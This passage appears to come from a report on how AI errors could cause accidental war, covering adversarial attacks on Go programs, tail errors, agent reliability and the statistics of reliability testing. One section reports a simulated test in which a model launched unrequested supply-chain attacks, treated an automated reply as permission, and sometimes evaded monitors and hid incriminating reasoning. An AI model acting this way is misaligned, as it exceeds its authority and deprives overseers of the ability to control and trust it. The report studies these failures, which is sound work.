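Deception also limits how much a better detector can help. The high-threshold detector in the earlier example gives one false alarm a year. In a crisis that makes an attack a thousand times more likely, about 91 percent of its alarms would be real. Suppose a third party then fakes attacks as often as real ones occur, and every fake sets off the alarm. The share of real alarms falls to 47 percent. Eliminating every ordinary false alarm would raise it only to 49 percent. The assumed number of fakes is probably far too high, but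 even with fewer fakes, deception accounts for a larger share of the remaining false alarms as a detector makes fewer ordinary errors.

States rarely gain from provoking a war against themselves. A government that wants a war can usually start one without deceiving its opponent's software, although it may want the opponent to appear to shoot first. This is a strong reason to doubt that a state would deliberately trigger its opponent's nuclear warning system.

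Tampering with an opponent's AI can lead to a war that neither side wanted at the outset. CSET describes how a state that interferes with an opponent's AI could cause failures it did not foresee, which might then spread to other systems. For example, an attempt to blind a warning system could make it report an attack. Discovering the tampering could also be dangerous, because a government that finds a backdoor may start to doubt whether its most important weapons would work or survive. If war already looks imminent, that government may choose to escalate while it still can. Both scenarios are hypothetical.

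A third party may have a stronger motive, since others would do the fighting. It could be a rival of both states, an armed group, or a faction inside one of the governments. It would usually have less access to military systems than a major power. Most such groups could not convincingly fake the signs of a missile attack across several kinds of sensor. Forging a manifest or video is much easier, so they are more likely to target intelligence reports than warning radars.

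### What an attacker needs

The attackers in the Go experiments had advantages that few real adversaries would have. They could query an unchanging copy of KataGo's network as often as they liked, and they could lose thousands of training games with no consequence except the computer time used. KataGo also received every move exactly as they played it.

A military adversary may not know which model the other side uses. A decoy has to look convincing in rain and from several angles, and each failed attempt can alert the target. To succeed, the adversary needs access, knowledge, a way to deliver the attack and an officer who acts on the result. If it has a 30 percent chance of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones, its chance of completing all four is less than 1 percent.

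Secrecy helps keep attackers out, but it may protect less than it seems to. If the military's internal chatbots are mostly copies of commercial ones, an adversary may be able to practice on a similar system. In the Go experiments, the attacker trained against KataGo won 6.1 percent of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against a third, ELF OpenGo, without practicing against either. If each game were independent, ten games at 6.1 percent would give a 47 percent chance of at least one win. People did better because they understood the weakness and could adapt. The Go expert also beat Leela Zero, even when Leela Zero used 100,000 visits.

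### How much defenses raise the cost

Developers can train a system on examples of attacks (*adversarial training*) or check inputs for signs of tampering. The best argument for these measures is that they don't have to stop every attack. Many third parties couldn't carry out an attack that takes years of work and a large computing budget, and a state that could may find easier ways to cause trouble.

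The Go results support this. The researchers report on their project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that defending against any fixed attack was "quick and easy". Against the program that had gone through nine rounds of training, one new attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, and further training did not help. During those nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo take too much computing power to be practical.

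However, the protection was uneven. The attacker that won 81 percent of games had used less than 5 percent of the computing power that went into the program it beat. At 256 visits, it needed less training to win over 60 percent of games than the original attacker had needed to beat the undefended version. A defense that is strong when a system has time to search can therefore be weak when the system has to answer fast, as a warning system might.

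Other ways of training may also help. *GARIP* (2026) reports that, in several small games, programs were harder to exploit if their training kept them close to a running average of their own past play. In one of the games, however, programs trained by ordinary self-play were the hardest to exploit. Training with random disturbances seems to prepare programs poorly for disturbances that an adversary chooses. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of the moves available to programs that play simplified poker, and a defense based on random removals did no better than standard training.

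A developer can also overestimate a defense by testing it against the wrong attacks. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared six defenses against 432 versions of one type of attack. The strongest 5 percent of attacks differed greatly from one defense to another. If a military tests a new system only with the attacks that beat the old one, it may miss the attacks that work on the new one and wrongly conclude that the system is secure.

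There is less evidence that input checks work. The closest example in the Go experiments was the rule against passing too early, which stopped the first attacker completely but did nothing against the ring trap. Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still searching for a weakness, but did not test any. Such a defense could work well against an attacker who has to probe the live system, but much less well against one who practices on a private copy.

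Defenders usually learn about an attack after it has worked. KataGo's developer could add the ring trap to the training data because losing a game of Go does no lasting harm. A military can likewise retrain its system after a decoy has wasted a missile, but if the first successful deception starts a war, retraining will come too late to prevent it. A person watching the game could have recognized KataGo's mistake and intervened, since even novices can learn to avoid the trap. Human review is a weaker safeguard against a forged document, because the forgery may also fool the person checking the system's answer.

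## Whether more capable systems make fewer extreme errors

Developers advertise new AI systems by their higher average accuracy, and armed forces adopt them partly for that reason. Whether this makes accidental escalation less likely depends on how tail errors change as average accuracy rises. The *joint improvement* hypothesis is that the knowledge and skill that remove routine errors remove tail errors at about the same pace. The *persistent tail* hypothesis is that routine errors become scarce while tail errors stay about as frequent, because they come from rare situations, crises and deception, for which ordinary training prepares a system poorly.

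A single number can express the difference. Suppose a new system's routine error rate is x times the old one's, with x below 1, and its error rate in critical cases changes as follows:

New critical error rate = old critical error rate × x^b

Under joint improvement, b is close to 1, so a tenfold cut in routine errors brings a tenfold cut in tail errors. Under a persistent tail, b is close to 0, and the same cut leaves tail errors almost unchanged. If b is 0.5, tail errors fall to about a third. The exponent can also be negative. System B in the earlier example made a fifth as many routine errors as system A but twice as many critical ones, so b was about −0.4.

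If extreme errors persist while other errors become rarer, they make up a growing share of the errors that remain, so the average error becomes more severe.

Nobody seems to have measured b for military judgments. The closest evidence comes from image recognition, driving and AI agents, where researchers can count errors.

### Familiar and unfamiliar images

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data also have higher accuracy after a distribution shift. The correlation was strong across tasks that included everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, and it held for different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. For these tasks, developers could reduce errors on unfamiliar images by building a more accurate model.

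The correlation can be strong even when b is small. Suppose accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent on familiar images and from 60 to 70 percent on shifted ones. If every model lies on the line between these two points, the correlation is perfect. But errors fall by 90 percent on familiar images and by only 25 percent on shifted ones, so b is about 0.12.

The correlation also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for some artificial shifts and for a set of tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that it can even reverse, so that the models most accurate on familiar data are the least accurate on shifted data. This can happen when some of the training labels are wrong and the inputs contain *nuisance features*, details with no bearing on the right answer, such as the background of a photograph. A model can fit the wrong labels by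 relying on those details. This does little harm while the details stay the same, but after a shift they change and mislead the model.

Archives of intelligence reports probably meet both conditions. Some past conclusions were wrong, and every report has incidental details such as its format and the office that wrote it. If a system has to memorize single examples of rare types, as Feldman argues, it will memorize some of the wrong conclusions too.

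It is less clear how often the reversal happens outside such conditions. These studies also measure average accuracy on shifted data, so a model could score well and still fail on the few shifted cases that matter most.

### Crashes over 271 million miles

Driving provides the best evidence that average accuracy and extreme errors improve together, because it has a natural measure of how bad an error was. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its number of crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

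| Severity of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and are approximate. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

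The reduction is greatest for the most serious crashes. If injury crashes of any kind stand in for routine errors and serious ones for tail errors, b is about 1.7. With only three serious crashes, b could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.6, but even the low end is above 1. Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 percent that are never reported to the police, but did not adjust the other two rows. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent, and the contrast with serious crashes would be slightly larger.

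Earlier peer-reviewed studies agree with the overall result. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues studied the first 7.14 million miles, to October 2023, and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85 percent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, that study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries. The latest figures use the same methods, but Waymo publishes them on its own website, along with the underlying data so that other researchers can check them.

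This comparison is between a machine and people, so it doesn't quite test what happens when one system becomes more capable. The human figures include drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones, which may explain part of Waymo's advantage in serious crashes. Waymo has also studied a tougher standard, an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it says nobody knows how many miles such people drive, and that number is needed to calculate their crash rate.

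The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and nearly half of Waymo's. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in some of the front-to-rear crashes a person presumably drove into the back of a Waymo.

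Driving is a favorable case for improving average accuracy and reducing extreme errors together. Engineers learn within seconds whether a car hit something, and the car's sensors record how it happened. Small errors also help reveal the causes of large ones. In about 41 percent of the collisions that Waymo reports, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. A late reaction that scratches a bumper in a parking lot could injure someone at a higher speed, so fixing its cause may prevent injuries too. By contrast, an analyst's misreading of a date in a memo reveals much less about the risk of misreading a ship's manifest, and the analyst may never discover either error.

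Few people gain from making a taxi crash, while a military opponent may try hard to deceive a warning system. Waymo can also choose where it operates and keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly, whereas a military can't postpone a crisis until its software is ready. None of the Waymo cities in the comparison gets much snow. Even in these easier conditions, three serious crashes are too few to establish how often the cars kill someone, which would take far more miles.

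### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An AI *agent* carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or changing a booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. The customer service test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

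Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agent's tools fail. They scored consistency as the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

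Reliability improved much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agent's confidence estimates. It rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on only some attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Many models still performed differently when a task was reworded.

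These results are often a good reason to supervise an agent, but they are weaker evidence for a persistent tail than they appear, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. For example, they measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. An old model that gets 60 percent of the originals and 54 percent of the reworded tasks right scores 0.9, and so does a new model that gets 90 and 81 percent. Yet errors on the reworded tasks have fallen from 46 to 19 percent, and b is about 0.6.

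The part of the study closest to tail errors shows improvement. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to check the agents' work for violations, such as changing an account without authorization or refunding the wrong amount. Recent models had markedly fewer violations, and each company's most capable models complied best. High-severity violations were rare. The overall score, and therefore the headline finding of a reliability plateau, excludes these results because the researchers regard safety violations as a tail phenomenon that an average would obscure. The test covered only 26 customer service tasks, so even several runs of each can't show whether a model would do something disastrous once in 10,000 attempts.

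The findings on confidence have a more direct military use. *Calibration*, the match between stated confidence and success rate, has improved noticeably. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. On the general tasks, it has not clearly improved, and it has worsened for some of the newest models. A model that always reports 80 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time has perfect calibration, but its confidence can't help an officer decide which answers to check. Handing doubtful cases to a person depends on discrimination, because a model that reports the same confidence when it fails as when it succeeds will keep cases it should pass on.

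### Random errors in long tasks

An agent's errors can be systematic or random. If a model answers the same question 30 times and gives the same wrong answer every time, the error is systematic. If its answers are scattered among several options, much of the error is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two using a standard result from statistics:

Error = bias² + variance

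Bias measures how far a model's typical answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers defined *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors are entirely random. They measured it on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

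Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This might be because harder questions take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate. They conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

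As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Total error fell with size on all questions, and fell fastest on the hardest, which supports the view that average accuracy and rare errors improve together. Incoherence is the random share of the error, so it can rise while random errors become rarer. For example, if total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and the random share rises from 50 to 70 percent, random error still falls from 0.20 to 0.07.

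Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones, because a user can ask several times and combine the answers. Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers lowered incoherence. But random errors make a single successful test less informative, because the model may answer the same question differently the next time.

Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On an older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. If the odds of success keep changing with task length at the same rate, the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. The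 curve is not reliable that far out, but it illustrates how much shorter a task may have to be before a model is dependable.

The tail persists only if the horizon at high reliability grows more slowly from one model to the next than the horizon at 50 percent. The gap between the two horizons doesn't show this by itself. If both horizons double, the curve keeps its shape, and the odds of success on any given task rise by about half. Errors on tasks that the model already does well then fall by about a third, whether the error rate was 1 percent or 1 in 10,000.

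### A newer model that attacked more often

A recent test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, found that a serious kind of failure increased from one model to the next. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI describes asking OpenAI's models to complete a cybersecurity test and watching whether they would attack targets outside it. A language model simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, to see what GPT-6 Astra would attempt without them.

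GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply chain attack, compromising software that others rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the test to local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

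By contrast, OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior than Sol. OpenAI stands to benefit from this finding, but the two results can both be true. Like system B, Astra may behave better across a broad range of ordinary work and worse in one unusual setting.

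Greater skill could explain part of the increase. If two models each attempt an attack in 40 percent of runs, but one succeeds in a sixth of its attempts and the other in three quarters, they complete the attack in about 7 and 30 percent of runs. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models. But even if a model becomes no more inclined to exceed its instructions, the consequences can get worse as it becomes more capable.

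For judgments about war, the test supports only the conclusion that extreme errors don't automatically become rarer with each new model. As with the wargames, the rates don't transfer to other settings, and a failure in 29.2 percent of runs is not rare. Astra also exceeded its authority rather than misjudging a fact, so its failure differs in kind from misreading a manifest. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The institute built the test around known incidents, and it says that spotting failures earlier models never had remains an open problem. An unprecedented misjudgment in a crisis would be such a failure.

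OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A military that relied on reading a model's reasoning to catch its mistakes could therefore miss a larger share of them, even if the model made fewer. That would raise c(s), the chance that an error leads to conflict.

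### Better than the people it replaces

An AI system reduces the risk of war if it makes fewer dangerous errors than the people who would otherwise make the same judgments, even if it still makes some. If analysts get 10 of every 100 critical cases wrong, a system that gets eight wrong is an improvement, however alarming those eight look afterwards. Refusing to use the system would lead to two more errors per 100 cases, though few people would blame them on the refusal.

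The comparison with people has to be about critical cases, where human error rates are barely known. Even in driving, which has many years of police reports and mileage data, researchers have to estimate how many human drivers' crashes were never reported to the police. There is no public count of the critical judgments that warning officers and analysts have made, or of how many were wrong. The known cases are a poor sample because people remember Petrov's success and the destruction of the Korean airliner, while an officer who quietly dismissed a faulty signal left little trace. The result also depends on which people the system is compared with. It might do better than a tired junior analyst working alone and still do worse than an experienced team with an hour to think.

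Horowitz (2026), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Texas National Security Review) that AI need not raise the risk of nuclear war. In Horowitz's view, many warnings about AI depend on the assumption that governments will act against their own interests. Horowitz argues that militaries want weapons that work and test them strictly, and that leaders have strong reasons not to hand nuclear decisions to a machine because they want to control escalation themselves. Algorithms might also prevent some of the fatal errors that tired, angry or badly trained people make in war. Software that recognized a launch sooner could give leaders more time, which would reduce the pressure to act on a false warning.

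This is a persuasive answer to the fear that a government will simply connect AI to its missiles, but it is less persuasive about AI used for intelligence and advice, as the ship incident illustrates. Wanting a system to work also doesn't guarantee that it will. The US Army wanted the Patriot to work and knew from tests that it misclassified objects.

Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability, and he doesn't claim that AI will be safe. He expects the risk to depend on how closely people's trust in a system matches its performance. Early on, people may trust a technology too much and stop looking for its errors. After some accidents, they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, and ignore a correct warning that an alarm is false. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance more closely.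 He thinks the danger is greatest when a military is enthusiastic enough about a system to deploy it while it still has serious flaws.

The risk can therefore rise before it falls, even if average accuracy and extreme errors improve together. Suppose a crude system gets 30 percent of critical cases wrong, but officers trust it so little that they act on only 5 percent of its errors. They then act on an error in 1.5 percent of critical cases. If a better system gets 10 percent wrong and officers act on half of those errors, the figure rises to 5 percent. With a mature system that gets 1 percent wrong, it falls to 0.6 percent, even if officers act on 60 percent of the errors. A military that stopped at the middle system would have cut its error rate by two thirds but more than tripled the number of errors it acted on.

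AI usually advises people rather than replacing them, so the relevant comparison is often between people with the system and people without it. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which volunteers performed a monitoring task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The experiment is more than 25 years old and its volunteers were not officers in a crisis, but it shows that adding an accurate adviser can make a person's judgments worse. Horowitz recommends training people in what algorithms can and can't do, and he and Lauren Kahn found that overconfidence in AI was greatest among people who knew a little about it.

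Horowitz also expects some countries to be more willing than others to take risks with AI. A government confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to accept an unreliable warning system for the sake of speed. One that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may be more tempted, and he names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as examples. The governments that rely most on AI in a crisis might therefore not have the best models, and a low error rate in a leading American or Chinese system would be little evidence that their software is reliable.

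## How far direct testing can go

The simplest way to measure a system's error rate is to give it cases with known answers and count its mistakes. This works well for common errors. When errors are rare, the test usually finds none, and that result is consistent with many different error rates.

### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a system errs with probability p on each case, and a tester gives it n cases. The cases are independent, so an error on one makes an error on another no more likely. They are also representative, meaning that they come from the same source as the cases the system will process in use. The chance that the system gets every case right is then (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

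(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. If the system makes one error in the test, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

| Upper bound on the error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
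| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

A perfect score on a 1,000-item benchmark shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent. An error rate of 0.3 percent would mean about 171,000 errors over the 57 million prompts that GenAI.mil received by May.

The score shows even less about critical cases, because a random sample of this size would probably contain none. To set a bound on the critical error rate, the tester has to use only critical cases. The earlier example had 100 of these a year, so 1,000 would take ten years to accumulate.

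"95 percent confidence" means that a system with an error rate above the bound would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95 percent chance of being good. If a military tests 20 models that all err in 0.3 percent of cases, on average one of them will get a perfect score, and the military may well buy that one.

The test is also hard for good systems to pass. To have a 95 percent chance of making no errors, a system needs an error rate about 58 times lower than the bound that the test supports.

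### Ten billion hours

Aircraft engineers encountered this problem decades ago. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

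Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software to this kind of standard. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is:

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10 billion hours

Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The airliner requirement of one failure per billion hours is ten times less strict, but by the rule of three, showing that a system meets it still takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies.

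Testers can also fix each bug as it appears and use the trend to predict the final failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from real programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98 percent after the first fix and less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

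The exception is a system that acts rarely and can be tested quickly, which may be true of systems that make military judgments. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. But a chatbot can read a manifest in seconds. At ten seconds each, 1,000 copies could read 30 million manifests in three and a half days.

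Checking the answers is a bigger obstacle than computing time. Butler and Finelli also noted that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct. If three experts each spent an hour on every case, 3,000 cases would take about four and a half years of one person's working time, and 30 million cases would take 45,000 years.

### What a clean record implies about the future

Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system is likely to keep working if it has already run for t₀ hours without a failure. They treated the failure rate λ as unknown and started with every value equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). For any given λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this chance over all values of λ gives:

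P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million. If a warning system has worked for ten years without a serious error, this formula gives it a 17 percent chance of going fifty more without one.

One objection is that nobody starts out thinking every failure rate is equally plausible. Littlewood and Strigini agree, so they considered an observer with real prior beliefs who wants to be 50 percent confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the observer must already be 46 percent confident before the test to reach 50 percent after it, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior beliefs.

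They also present data from tests of a command and control system whose programmers fixed faults as they found them. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later fixes remove faults that would seldom have caused trouble. In data from other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time.

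### 275 million miles

Road deaths are much more common than the failures that worry aircraft engineers, but testing for them still takes a very long time. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives about 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

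It takes much longer to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20 percent lower, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate this kind of safety by test driving before they released their cars for public use. Waymo has now recorded nearly 275 million miles, but much of that came from cars that were already carrying passengers. A military can't measure how often its system starts wars by deploying it and recording the results.

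### Why crises are harder to test

Testers of cars and aircraft can collect more miles or flight hours, but critical cases arise only when events produce them. At 100 cases a year, it would take 30 years without an error to support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the error rate, and by then the weapons, governments and opponents would have changed. Testers can write their own cases, but these are drawn from what the writers can imagine rather than from what will happen.

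Simulated cases are also rarely independent. The wargame benchmark of Jensen and colleagues has 9,514 prompts, but they are variations on 151 scenarios. Suppose a model got every answer right on a similar benchmark that had agreed answers. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the model's error rate would be 0.03 percent. If a model that got one version of a scenario right always got the rest right, there would be only 151 separate tests, and the bound would be 2 percent. The right bound is probably in between, but testers seldom know where. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore treats the dependence between tests as another unknown, and requires an assessor to state a degree of belief about it.

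It can also be impossible to tell whether an answer was right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether it needed to brake. This is feasible for a few seconds of traffic. If a government puts its forces on alert and no attack follows, the alarm may have been false, or the alert may have deterred the attack. Even in the ship incident, the right answer is not publicly known.

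The records also need to show whether each error was a false alarm or a miss. Salako and Muhammad compared cautious assessors who see a system fail once after a long run of successes. An assessor who knows only that the system failed can regain confidence after enough further successes, but one who also knows the type of failure may never regain it, because a good system might almost never fail in that way. This changes if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. Leaving out the type of failure can therefore make a claim look stronger than it should, even when the assessor is trying to be careful.

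Software updates weaken a system's test record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only for the version that produced them, and that every new version of a self-driving car needs some road testing. Most updates probably improve a system, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to rule out a bad fix seems to be another long run without failures. Developers replace leading AI models within months, so a 30-year test of one would be useless even if a military were willing to run it.

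### Mistakes in the answer key

Mislabeled test items limit how low an error rate a benchmark can measure. Suppose each item is a yes-or-no question, a share m of the items have the wrong label, and the system errs at rate e regardless of the labels. A correct answer to a mislabeled item counts as an error, and a wrong answer to it counts as correct. The measured error rate is then:

Measured error rate = e(1 − m) + m(1 − e) = e + m − 2em

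When e is zero, this equals m, so a perfect system appears to make as many errors as there are wrong labels. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a system that errs once in 1,000 cases will make about 11 apparent errors on a 1,000-item test, and one that errs once in 100,000 cases will make about 10. The second system is a hundred times as reliable, but chance would hide a difference of one item. A longer test would help only if the developer also knew the share of wrong labels very precisely.

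The share of wrong labels can be far higher than 1 percent, as it was in the original version of the customer service test that Rabanser and colleagues used. When the answer key contains errors, a near-perfect score is also suspicious. If 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a system scores 999, it must have given the wrong answer to at least nine of those ten items. It may have seen the answer key in training, or learned the same mistakes elsewhere.

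Developers can fix much of this with little work by asking experts to recheck only the items on which the system and the label disagree. This doesn't catch items that both get wrong in the same way, and it works only if the experts can agree on the answer. They can usually settle whether a picture shows a tank, but they may never agree on whether a government should have treated an ambiguous radar track as an attack. If experts dispute 5 percent of the answers in a test of crisis judgments, the test can't distinguish a 1 percent error rate from a 0.1 percent one, however many items it includes.

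### Using evidence from before the test

Testers usually have some evidence about a system's reliability before they test it. Engineers may have built it carefully, checked parts of it mathematically or seen similar systems work well. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a *prior*, a probability for every possible error rate. Few people could justify a full prior, and when tests produce so few failures, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the prior's details.

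*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires the assessor to state only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the design met its target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favorable result.

Suppose a military wants 95 percent confidence that a system errs in at most 1 in 10,000 cases. The developers aimed for 1 in a million, and an assessor believes with probability θ that they succeeded. If they did, the least favorable assumption is that the error rate is exactly 1 in a million. If they failed, it is that the rate is just over 1 in 10,000, because such a system is the hardest to tell from a good one. After n correct answers and no errors, the odds that the system is good are:

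Odds = θ/(1 − θ) × (0.999999/0.9999)^n

The military needs a probability of 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. With θ at 90 percent, the odds start at 9 to 1, so the test only has to raise them by a factor of 2.1.

| Confidence before the test that the design met its target | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | None |

The rule of three requires 30,000 trials for the same claim. Good prior evidence can therefore cut the testing by three quarters, while a skeptical assessor needs more than 30,000 trials. In the last row, an assessor who starts with 95 percent confidence needs no test at all, so a developer's optimism could replace evidence.

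A single error would raise the number of trials needed from 7,500 to at least 54,000, because a bad system in this example is about a hundred times as likely to make an error as a good one. No number of error-free trials can support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in a million, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates lower than that.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that they were at least as safe. An assessor who was only 10 percent confident would need 476 million.

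They also calculated the effect of an update. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles and the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99 percent confidence, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80 percent about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has direct evidence that the design met its target, only a moderate belief that the new version is as good as the old one. For a new language model, 99 percent confidence that it is no worse in every setting that matters would be hard to justify, since GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than its predecessors in AISI's simulations.

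### Where the prior would come from

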